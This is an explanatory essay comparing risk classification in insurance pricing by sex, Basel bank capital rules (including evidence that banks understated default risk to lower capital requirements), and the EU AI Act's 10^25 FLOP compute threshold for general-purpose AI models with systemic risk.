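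Sex would easily pass most of these tests as a predictor of pension costs. The standard requires actuaries to obey the law, but not to consider whether people should pay for having a given trait. Where the law bans pricing by sex, it suggests ignoring sex when setting prices but separating men and women when testing whether the scheme can survive financially.

The Actuarial Standards Board has proposed a somewhat stricter revision, which would require a rational explanation for the link between a trait and risk, though still not proof that the trait causes the risk. Actuaries would also have to consider unintended bias and understand how the law treats protected groups. Comments on the draft closed in May 2024, and the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still listed it as unfinished in 2026.

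### What makes a price fair

The actuarial view of fairness is that people with equal risks should pay equal prices, and people with higher risks should pay more. This is a reasonable demand from the point of view of the men in Los Angeles, because their pensions would on average run for fewer years and equal contributions would make them pay for part of the women's pensions. Somebody has to pay for longer lives, and charging the group that lives longer seems more neutral than charging the other group. Overcharged people may also leave a voluntary scheme. This had not happened in Los Angeles, where a man could leave the pension plan only by leaving his job.

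The principle of equal prices for equal risks does not determine which classes an insurer should use. A 65-year-old woman who smokes belongs to the class of women, who tend to live long, and to the class of smokers, who don't. Her life expectancy depends on which class is used, and both figures can be accurate averages. Arizona's insurers used age and sex but ignored smoking, drinking, weight and medical history, so they reduced this woman's annuity as they did other women's, although she was less likely than most of them to live long. Stevens cited figures from around 1950 in which 20-year-old men could expect to live to 70.9 if married and only 60.6 if divorced. That gap is much larger than the "few years" between the Department's men and women, yet employers did not usually charge married men more for their pensions.

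Norris's lawyer, Amy Jo Gittler, made a more personal objection, telling the justices that "we must treat individuals as individuals, not as group statistics". On this view, a woman who will die at 67 has a complaint even if the mortality table is accurate, because her employer takes money from her based on how long other women live, and she cannot show that she is different.

One reply is that every prediction about an individual relies on generalization. *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, argues that even judgements that look individual rest on what is usually true of similar cases. *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985), by the insurance law scholar Kenneth Abraham, discusses the same problem in insurance. Even pricing by a driver's own crash record relies on the generalization that drivers with past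 crashes have, as a group, more crashes in future. Some of these drivers were unlucky and will never crash again, but their higher premiums help cover the crashes of the others, much as women in Los Angeles who died early helped pay for the pensions of women who lived longer.

Schauer's reply works against anyone who rejects all generalizations, but it works less well against the more modest demand that whoever sorts people should use the relevant evidence they can reasonably get about each person and let that person contest the result. Arizona's tables arguably did not meet that demand, because an insurer can ask about smoking. Powell's defense was that measuring every trait related to mortality would cost too much, while age and sex are cheap to verify and do not change. That is a fair objection to collecting family medical histories, but a weaker one to asking a single question about cigarettes.

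Others object to charging people for traits they cannot control. A smoker can quit and a reckless driver can slow down, but a woman can do little about the average lifespan of women. The actuarial standard favors traits that customers cannot manipulate, so the more fixed a trait is, the more useful it is to insurers and the more objectionable to these critics. But lack of control cannot be the whole objection, since most people accept that life insurance costs more for the old. Age differs from sex in that nearly everyone who lives long enough will be in both the cheap and the expensive classes.

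The comparison with race is a stronger argument against relying on accuracy alone. Stevens noted that a white baby born in the United States in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. If accurate averages justified charging women more for pensions, they would also justify charging white workers more or paying them smaller pensions. Marshall thought Title VII plainly forbade that, and saw no basis in the statute for treating sex differently. Burger replied that the law contained an exception for sex alone. That may answer the legal argument, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should justify classifying people by sex but not by race.

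Solidarity is another reason to ignore a difference in risk. Ordinary insurance shares the cost of bad luck after people buy a policy, and solidarity extends this to differences that existed before. For example, the European directive requires insurers to spread the costs of pregnancy and maternity across both sexes. Dionne and Rothschild's analysis of compulsory insurance implies that people who did not know which group they would belong to would prefer to share such costs.

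But equal pricing doesn't always move money in the direction that supporters of solidarity would want. A pension that ignores both sex and race transfers money from groups with shorter lives to groups with longer ones. On the 1973 figures, the transfer probably went from nonwhite workers to white workers, although the gap in life expectancy would have been smaller at retirement age than at birth. Anyone who defends equal prices on grounds of solidarity therefore has to say which groups should support which others.

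### What a ban on sex-based prices does

A ban on sex-based pricing may redistribute less money than its supporters expect, because insurers and customers respond to it. In *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* (2009), Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild simulated such a ban for annuities in Britain, where the law then required people to turn tax-favored retirement savings into an annuity but let them choose which kind. They estimated how mortality varied among annuity buyers, including differences that insurers could not observe, and modeled how people spend their savings over a lifetime. They used both to work out which contracts insurers would sell with and without the ban.

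In the model, insurers can offer annuities with different payment schedules. People who expect to die early prefer larger early payments, and men are more likely to expect this. The insurer can therefore separate some short-lived customers from long-lived ones without asking anyone's sex, much as Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers separate customers by how much cover they choose. Finkelstein and colleagues found that this sorting could halve the transfer from men to women, compared with a rule that made everyone buy the same annuity. They estimated that the efficiency loss was small relative to the transfer. These results come from a simulation, but they suggest that a ban does more when the regulator also limits the choice of contracts.

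Car insurers that are banned from using sex can give more weight to other traits. Suppose men cost an insurer an average of $1,000 a year and women $800. Half its customers are builders, of whom nine in ten are men, and half are nurses, of whom nine in ten are women. Occupation has no effect on driving. Before the ban, each person pays the average cost for their sex. If the insurer stops using sex and ignores occupation, everyone pays $900. If it prices by occupation instead, builders pay $980 and nurses $820.

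The average man then pays $964 and the average woman $836, so the gap between them is $128 instead of the original $200. Nearly two-thirds of the difference has returned, although nobody's price depends on their sex. The ban has made things worse for a woman who works as a builder, because she now pays $180 more than her expected cost and $160 more than a male nurse who costs more to insure.

There is some evidence that this has happened. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015), the economist Stephen McDonald compared British car insurance quotes for people in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations before and after *Test-Achats* took effect. He found signs that insurers had begun to charge young drivers in male-dominated jobs relatively more. Insurers need not have meant to get round the ruling, because a statistical model that no longer includes sex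 will automatically give more weight to occupation if occupation helps to predict sex.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call this proxy discrimination in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). The term covers cases in which a seemingly neutral trait is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it correlates with a protected one. The discriminator need not intend this or even know about it. They argue that machine-learning systems will tend to discriminate this way whenever a protected trait predicts the outcome and the law keeps that trait out of the data, because the systems can search through many possible substitutes.

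An insurer can check for the problem by estimating costs from sex and occupation together. It can then set prices using only the separate effect of occupation and apply the average effect of sex to everyone. In the invented example, occupation predicts nothing once the insurer knows a driver's sex, so it would fail the Commission's test of being a true risk factor in its own right, and everyone would pay $900 again. If builders also drove more miles at night, part of the cost difference would remain, and the insurer could charge for it. This method requires the insurer to keep collecting data on sex, which the Commission's guidelines allow, even though it may not use sex to set individual prices.

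### Which arguments apply to firms

Standard No. 12 covers the classification of "individuals or entities", so its technical tests apply to companies as much as to people. Several of the moral arguments apply less easily to companies. Title VII and the European Charter protect people from being sorted by traits with a long history of prejudice, and Stevens worried that classifying employees by sex or race would help preserve traditional assumptions about those groups. A company that has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations does not belong to such a group. *Manhart* would also give it little support, since Stevens regarded averaging across different risks as normal in insurance unless the law protects the trait that divides them.

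The objection about control is also weak for AI developers, who decide how much compute to use. It has some force for a model trained before the threshold became law, because nobody can reduce the compute already used to train it. Solidarity is harder to apply to competing companies than to citizens or colleagues, and how AI developers should share burdens depends on other considerations, such as what they can afford.

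Equal treatment for equal risks applies to firms, so two developers whose models are equally dangerous can reasonably ask for the same duties, even if one used more compute. But a regulator can grant this only if it can estimate the danger, and an actuary would have trouble calling a compute threshold equitable without some estimate of the expected harm from models above and below it.

The case for requiring individual evidence may be even stronger for AI models than for pensions. Burger defended group statistics because nobody can test how long a person will live, and he accepted that an employer must not exclude a woman from heavy work if she can show she is strong enough. A developer can use a capability evaluation to show, at least in part, that its model is harmless. A compute threshold is therefore easier to justify, under both Burger's and Stevens's reasoning, as a presumption the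 developer can rebut than as a permanent classification.

To decide how much a good evaluation result should count, regulators could apply a test like the Commission's for engine size and check whether compute still predicts danger among models with the same results. If it doesn't, they need compute only until those results are available. But if evaluations miss abilities that larger training runs tend to produce, a high-compute model that passes is still more likely to be dangerous than a low-compute one that passes, and regulators would have reason to keep some duties on it.

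## Bank capital rules and the loans inside each risk class

From 1988, bank regulators sorted loans into a few crude risk classes. In 2007 they began to let banks estimate each borrower's risk themselves. In Germany, those estimates understated the risk most where a low estimate most reduced the capital the bank had to hold.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank that lends 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 of capital, can lose 8 before its depositors lose anything. Banks tend to hold too little capital because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue leave other people with part of the loss. Regulators set minimum capital requirements to limit this moral hazard.

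### One requirement for every company

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called Basel I, set a common minimum for international banks. The committee brought together central banks and supervisors from twelve countries. They gave each type of asset a risk weight and required capital worth 8% of the weighted total:

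required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country (mostly rich countries) | 0% | 0 |
| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
| Homeowner, with the loan fully secured by a mortgage | 50% | 4 |
| Private company | 100% | 8 |

Countries could also use a 10% weight for some public bodies. But every private company had the same weight, so a bank needed 8 of capital for a loan of 100, whether it lent to the safest multinational or a struggling manufacturer. It needed only 1.6 to lend the same amount to a shaky bank in an OECD country.

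The committee acknowledged that it had made "broad-brush judgements" in setting the classes, and it warned banks not to treat the weights as a guide to pricing. Its main alternative was a flat ratio of capital to total assets, which would have required as much capital for a government bond as for a company loan and so discouraged banks from holding safe assets. The weights avoided that problem and made banks in different countries easier to compare. They were also simple to apply, since a supervisor mostly needed to know who the borrower was.

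Some boundaries were abrupt. The committee used the length of a bank's promise to lend to a company as a proxy for its risk. A promise lasting more than a year required capital equal to 4% of the amount promised, while one lasting exactly a year required none.

### Riskier loans for the same capital

Suppose a safe company has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year and pays interest 0.5 percentage points above the bank's cost of funds. A weak company has a 2% chance of defaulting and pays 2.5 points above it. If the bank loses 45% of a loan when a borrower defaults, it expects to earn about 0.46 a year on 100 lent to the safe company and 1.60 on 100 lent to the weak one. The bank must hold 8 of capital against either loan, so its return on capital is about 6% for the safe loan and 20% for the weak one. A bank that swaps safe loans for weak ones multiplies its expected losses by twenty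 without changing its reported capital ratio.

Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, call this cherry-picking. They reviewed more than 130 papers on capital requirements for the Basel Committee and found no reliable evidence on whether Basel I had caused it. The available data did not show how risky the loans inside each class were, so researchers had to infer the riskiness of whole banks from their share prices. Using that method, Furlong (1988) found that risk at large American banks doubled after an earlier set of US capital rules took effect in 1981. But risk rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital, so it is doubtful that the rules caused the increase. A regulator who records only the class of each loan will have the same difficulty seeing whether risk within a class has changed.

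The evidence was better for regulatory capital arbitrage through securitization, in which a bank sells a bundle of loans to a separate company that pays for them by issuing bonds. To reassure the bondholders, the bank often promises to cover losses up to a set amount. Suppose a bank sells $1,000 of loans to companies, expects to lose $5 on them and promises to cover the first $20 of losses. Before the sale, it needed $80 of capital. Afterwards, under the American version of the rules, it needed $20, the full amount of the promise. Yet it would still bear all the losses unless they exceeded $20, four times what it expected.

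By March 1998, the ten largest US bank holding companies had securitized about $200 billion of loans other than mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitize for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, so only part of this was arbitrage. Still, Jackson and colleagues concluded that the practice was starting to make some large banks' capital ratios meaningless. David Jones, a member of their working group, returned to the problem in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000).

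Required capital exceeded what banks themselves thought prudent by the widest margin for their safest loans, so banks had the most reason to move those loans off their books. Safe drivers leave an insurer that charges everyone the average price for much the same reason, and in both cases those that remain are riskier on average.

Basel I may still have done some good. The average capital ratio of major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Investor pressure and arbitrage may each explain part of the increase, but several studies found that firmly enforced standards made weak banks rebuild their capital faster.

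### Letting banks estimate their own risk

The committee's next agreement, Basel II, let a bank choose between standard weights and its own models. The standard weights could now reflect a credit rating from an outside agency, but few European companies had one. A bank that used its own models had to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Under the more advanced version of this approach, the bank also estimated how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe by then. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement.

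This was close to individual rating in insurance, and it largely removed the reward for cherry-picking. With standard values for the other inputs, a loan of 100 to a company with a 0.06% chance of default needed roughly 2 in capital instead of 8, while a loan to a risky company could need more than 13. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to show they had used it internally for at least three years. But the formula gave the right amount of capital only if estimated defaults matched actual defaults on average.

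Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested this with the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. On the loans covered by it between 2008 and 2012, these banks reported an average default probability of 1.8%, and 2.6% of the loans defaulted. The shortfall was greatest among the loans that the banks rated safest:

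| Loans grouped by reported default probability | Actual defaults relative to reported | Capital per 100 lent, using reported probabilities | Capital per 100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 9 times | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

By this measure, Basel I's flat 8% requirement would have been closer to the right amount than the requirements from the banks' own models in three of the four groups, but much too low for the riskiest quarter. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

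Some of the pattern in the table could come from honest error. The loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk the bank underestimated by chance. But chance alone would also make the loans with the highest estimates default less often than predicted, and they defaulted more often. The recession of 2008 and 2009 is not a good explanation either, because the same 45 banks predicted a default rate of 2.6% on other loans that had yet to move to the new approach, and the actual rate was 2.2%.

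The delay in moving those loans also allowed a stricter test. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so a company might borrow from two banks when only one had moved its portfolio to the new approach. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but a low estimate reduced required capital only at the bank that had moved. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, correcting that gap would raise required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. This is much less than 76%, but it is better evidence of the incentive's effect, because the larger figure also includes anything else that made the models too optimistic.

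Banks with less spare capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than banks with more. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, even to the same company, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they reported. The researchers could infer interest rates for only a small part of the sample, so the rates are weaker evidence than the default figures.

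Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and the worst underestimates were on newly issued loans. Staff may have left out unfavorable information that did not appear in a company's accounts, or the bank with the most optimistic estimate may have tended to offer the best terms and win the business. In either case, the bank ended up with too little capital. Plosser and Santos (2014) and Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found similar underreporting in other settings.

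The approved models were nevertheless better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers. A regulator would find it hard to keep the ranking and scale up the default probabilities, because the correction would have to be about ninefold for the safest group and only 1.2-fold for the riskiest. It would also have to vary with each bank's capital, and banks would adapt to it.

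Only large banks could afford to build the models and get them approved. These banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard weights, so the finer system also shifted business away from smaller competitors. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the reform did more harm than good, since the extra lending may have had benefits.

### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee also found that banks disagreed about identical loans. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes a 2013 exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolio. For a bank with a true capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the reported figure by up to two percentage points in either direction.

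Regulators responded partly by inspecting the models. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank made more than 5,000 findings about banks' models and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (the total to which the 8% applies) by about €275 billion. At 8%, that increase required about €22 billion of extra capital.

In 2017 the Basel Committee also agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can lower its requirement:

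risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (72.5% × the figure under standard weights)

In the committee's example, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76 with its own methods and 140 with the standard weights. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so at 8% the bank needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08. This is still less than the 11.2 it would need under the standard weights alone, but lowering its own estimate further would not reduce the requirement.

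But the floor brings back part of the original problem. When it determines a bank's requirement, lending another 100 to a company with a standard weight of 100% adds 5.8 to the capital the bank needs, whether the company is strong or weak. The EU has softened this until the end of 2032 by allowing a weight of 65% for some companies without a credit rating, if the bank estimates their default probability at 0.5% or less. The extra capital then falls to about 3.8. For these companies, a bank therefore needs about 2 less capital per 100 lent if it estimates 0.5% instead of 0.6%, so the floor depends partly on the banks' own estimates, whose influence it was meant to limit.

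The floor's future is uncertain. The EU is phasing it in, at 55% in 2026 and 72.5% from 2030. At 55%, the floor in the committee's example is 77, so it barely affects the bank. In March 2026, the United States proposed having no general floor, but it also proposed barring large banks from using their own models for credit risk, which would remove most of the need for one. In July, the European Commission promised "clear proposals" to reform the floor, though its financial services commissioner played down abolishing it (The Star, *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat*, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reported that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest cut in requirements by 2033.

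France's bank regulator wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, October 2026). The French regulator's deputy head argues that inspections and repairs have already dealt with the variation between models (Alexander, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, December 1, 2026). Arnal and Lannoo, however, wrote in June that material variation persisted even after the inspections. Having banks assess another common portfolio would help settle the disagreement. The European Banking Authority aimed to advise on future revisions by the end of the year (Wilkes, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*, 2026).

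### Who supplies the number

Any regulator who sorts by risk may face the same choice between a crude measure that outsiders can check, such as training compute, and a finer one that the regulated firm supplies, such as a developer's own capability evaluations. The crude measure misses differences within each class, and firms can exploit them. The finer one may capture those differences, but it can become less accurate once a low risk estimate saves the firm money. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors build the banks' risk models would solve this, because banks would still change their lending to suit the model.

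How much a regulator should trust the finer measure depends a lot on how soon it would discover that the measure was wrong. German supervisors had thousands of defaults to compare with the banks' predictions, but they did not correct the underestimates during the five years of the study, partly because they examined models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Where failures are much rarer than loan defaults, a regulator has more reason to keep a crude minimum and to seek a second estimate from someone who gains nothing from a low number.

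## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act first classifies general-purpose AI models by training compute, a crude measure that outsiders can estimate, and lets finer evidence change the result. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it does not belong in the stricter class, and the European Commission may move a model below the threshold into that class. In insurance terms, this is class rating that individual rating can override in either direction.

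### Two lines and two sets of duties

The Act, in force since August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition sets no compute threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

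The 10^23 FLOP line is a proxy for parameter count, which is itself a proxy. An explanatory recital in the Act treats a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as a sign of generality, and training such a model typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. Parameter count and compute can give different results. Of the eight models the Commission used as examples, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the line, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 and falls above it. The line is also only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even below 10^23.

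Developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release it under a truly open-source license are exempt from the first two requirements.

The stricter class is for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, so the burden is on its provider to show that it does not.

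The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the four duties that Article 55 adds for this class. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Open-source developers lose their exemptions. The duties last as long as the model is in use and are the same whether it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train or fifty times as much, although the safeguards should be proportionate to the risk.

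### Appeals in both directions

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed 10^25 operations or will cross it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notification will often come before training begins. Under Article 52, it may include arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them.

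The stricter duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. If the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again.

A developer cannot take its model out of the class by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. This seems right, because if safeguards were enough to take a model out of the class, the developer would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

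The main way for a model to leave the class depends more on how it ranks against other models than on how dangerous it is. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model that was among the best in 2024 may therefore have a good case for leaving the class in 2026, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. Developers may also argue that a model among the most advanced poses no systemic risk. The guidelines rule out safeguards as proof of this but don't explain what would count.

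The Commission may also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU. Designation can therefore consider popularity, which compute does not measure. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

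The two appeals correct errors at different speeds. The developer of a harmless model above the line has a strong incentive to appeal, because it keeps its extra duties until the Commission accepts its case. If a hazardous model falls below the line, its developer has no extra duties until the Commission notices the model and tells the developer. The Commission will probably know least about the models that designation is meant to catch, because nobody has to notify it of them, and developers of open-source models need not even keep the technical documentation that it could otherwise request.

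The Commission has been able to accept rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025. It is unclear whether it has done either yet, so it is hard to judge how much evidence each decision would require.

### What counts toward the total

The line applies to cumulative training compute, which the Commission takes to mean all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers pre-training and fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks or styles. It also covers generating private synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces), including data the developer discards. If a developer merges several models or starts from an existing one, the compute used to train those models counts too.

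Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and synthetic data that is publicly accessible. They may also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which a model, usually smaller, learns from a stronger model's outputs.

Two groups of researchers would draw the boundary elsewhere. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, co-written by Lennart Heim, who also wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler. It proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Ordinary synthetic text would not count, since a developer could reuse it to train another model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would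 count nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, including the training of a parent model. They warn that developers could otherwise shift work into exempt activities. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the training of the stronger model it had learned from.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A developer trains a parent model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a new model with 70 billion parameters on those trillion tokens and 14 trillion others, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

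| Rule | What it counts | Total for the new model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues' test | Training of the new model | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the line |
| European Commission | Also all the private synthetic text | 1.03 × 10^25 | Above the line |
| Casper and colleagues' principle | Also the training of the parent | 4.6 × 10^25 | Above the line |

The Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate the discarded text, which puts the model above the line. If the parent model had generated only the trillion tokens the developer kept, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24 operations. The developer could also apparently return the model to the lower class by publishing all the synthetic text, though this would not make the model safer. Casper and colleagues suggest closing that loophole by counting anything the same developer has recently released.

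There is still a case for leaving out the parent's training compute. One large model can be used to train dozens of small ones, and counting its compute each time would put even very weak models above the line. The parent's developer also has separate duties for that model if it releases it in the EU. But leaving out the parent's compute makes the total a less reliable guide to what a distilled model can do than it is for a model trained from scratch, because much of the distilled model's ability comes from the parent's training.

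Measurement adds more uncertainty. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so a model that really took almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could stay below the line on an honest estimate, as could the model in the example. Erben and colleagues compared two standard methods, one based on the chips used and one on the model's size and data, which differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both, since a large gap could reveal an error or an omission. The figures come from the developers, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking them. An estimation error of this size hardly matters for a model at 10^26, but it gives developers close to the line some choice over their class.

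### When another company modifies a model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original, the company becomes the provider of the modified model, which is in the stricter class if the original was. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original's compute uses one-third of the threshold for the original's class instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the stricter class.

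The fraction is meant to treat large and small models equally, because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use up to about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming its provider. Yet a model trained from scratch with that much compute would fall into the stricter class.

The Commission expects few companies to reach the one-third threshold for now. It reasons that a modification below the threshold is unlikely to change a model's capabilities or risks very much. Some of the evidence that Erben and colleagues collected suggests otherwise. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model using about 2% as much compute as its original training, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68%. This suggests that a compute fraction is a poor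 guide to how much a modification changes a model, although one test of a small model doesn't prove that the same would happen with dangerous abilities in a large one.

### The 10 to 20 most advanced models

The same evidence is also relevant to the line at 10^25. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They point to another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, which used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training, and this later training made it much better at reasoning. Some models also improve their answers by using more compute when they respond, which measures of training compute don't include.

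Counting fine-tuning in the total, as the EU does, only partly solves this. If 2% more compute makes a model much more capable, the total rises by only 2%, and the model will almost certainly stay in the same class. The study does not conclude that pre-training no longer matters. Smaller models that do well on one test tend to be less flexible across subjects, and later training seems to need a strong base.

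Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the line to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine, rather than to capture every model above some level of capability. Compute is better suited to this narrower purpose. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, but they have tended to put the savings into larger models, so the largest training runs still tend to produce the strongest ones.

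The study argues that 10^25 is too low because it captures many earlier-generation models that it considers unlikely to pose systemic risks. It recommends raising the line to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, and suggests tying the line to the largest known training runs as an alternative. The study presents its authors' opinions, not the Commission's.

Raising the line makes sense if its purpose is to learn what new models can do, since a regulator with limited staff should then concentrate on the few most advanced ones. But covering every model with a certain dangerous ability would require lowering the line as methods improve. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and ask the authorities to choose. They expect older models to become less of a concern as society adapts, for example by using newer models for defense. That may be true of cyberattacks, where defenders can fix the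 weaknesses that a model finds, but how quickly it would happen with biological weapons is less clear. They also concede that researchers poorly understand how capability relates to systemic risk, so their confidence about older models is largely a judgement.

The study points to designation as a way to cover hazardous models that a higher line would miss. But if the line were raised to 10^26, providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have to notify the Commission, so it would have to find the hazardous ones itself.

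### Fixed and relative lines

A fixed line captures more models every year as training runs grow, and Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI compute, assuming it grows about 4.1-fold a year, and allocated 30 to 40% of it to training models that developers release. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

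| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| One-tenth of the largest training run so far | not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

The relative line captures a stable number of models each year because it rises with the largest training run. Its forecasts count each year's releases, while the forecasts for the fixed lines are running totals, so the difference is smaller than it looks. At 15 models a year, the relative line would capture about 60 over four years, still well below the running total of 165.

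These totals may overstate the number of models with duties under the Act, because some developers will release a model only outside the EU and some large image and video models may not count as general-purpose. The totals could also be too low, because the forecast relies on a database of notable models, which misses others, and leaves out modified versions. The forecast's range depends heavily on guesses about how much of the world's AI compute goes into the largest training run.

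The forecast extrapolates from data that end in 2023, so the April 2025 counts, about 16 months into the forecast period, come too early to test its figures for 2028. If the number above 10^25 grew at a constant annual rate from 30 to 165, it would be about 60 in December 2026. A count well above or below that would suggest that the median forecast is wrong. Any count is partly an estimate, because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or how they trained them.

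The forecast also implies that moving the line to 10^26 would achieve the study's aim only briefly. If the total grew from 2 models to 81 at a steady percentage rate, it would pass 20 during 2027, and the Commission would have to raise the line again to keep the group small.

A line at one-tenth of the largest training run would avoid these repeated decisions. Two models had passed 10^26 by April 2025, so the line would have been above 10^25 by then. It would rise tenfold about every year and a half at the growth rates Kumar and Manning report for individual models, which are four to five times a year.

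But a relative line makes one developer's duties depend on what another does. A company planning a training run could not be sure which class its model would be in, because a rival might be secretly training a larger one. And if ten companies each had a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and one of them released a new model trained with twenty times as much compute, the other nine companies' models could all fall below the line without becoming any safer. So a relative line suits a regulator who wants to study the newest models, but it would be a bad way to decide who has to keep safeguards in place.

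The Act could use a fixed threshold for permanent duties and a relative one for intensive examination. At present, Article 51 sets a fixed threshold as a proxy for capabilities that the Act defines relative to the most advanced models, and the gap between the two widens each year. As training runs grow, more developers of models above 10^25 operations will have a good argument that their models are no longer among the most advanced. If they make it, the Commission may have to spend much of its limited capacity deciding which models to exempt.

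### Enforcement and the line in late 2026

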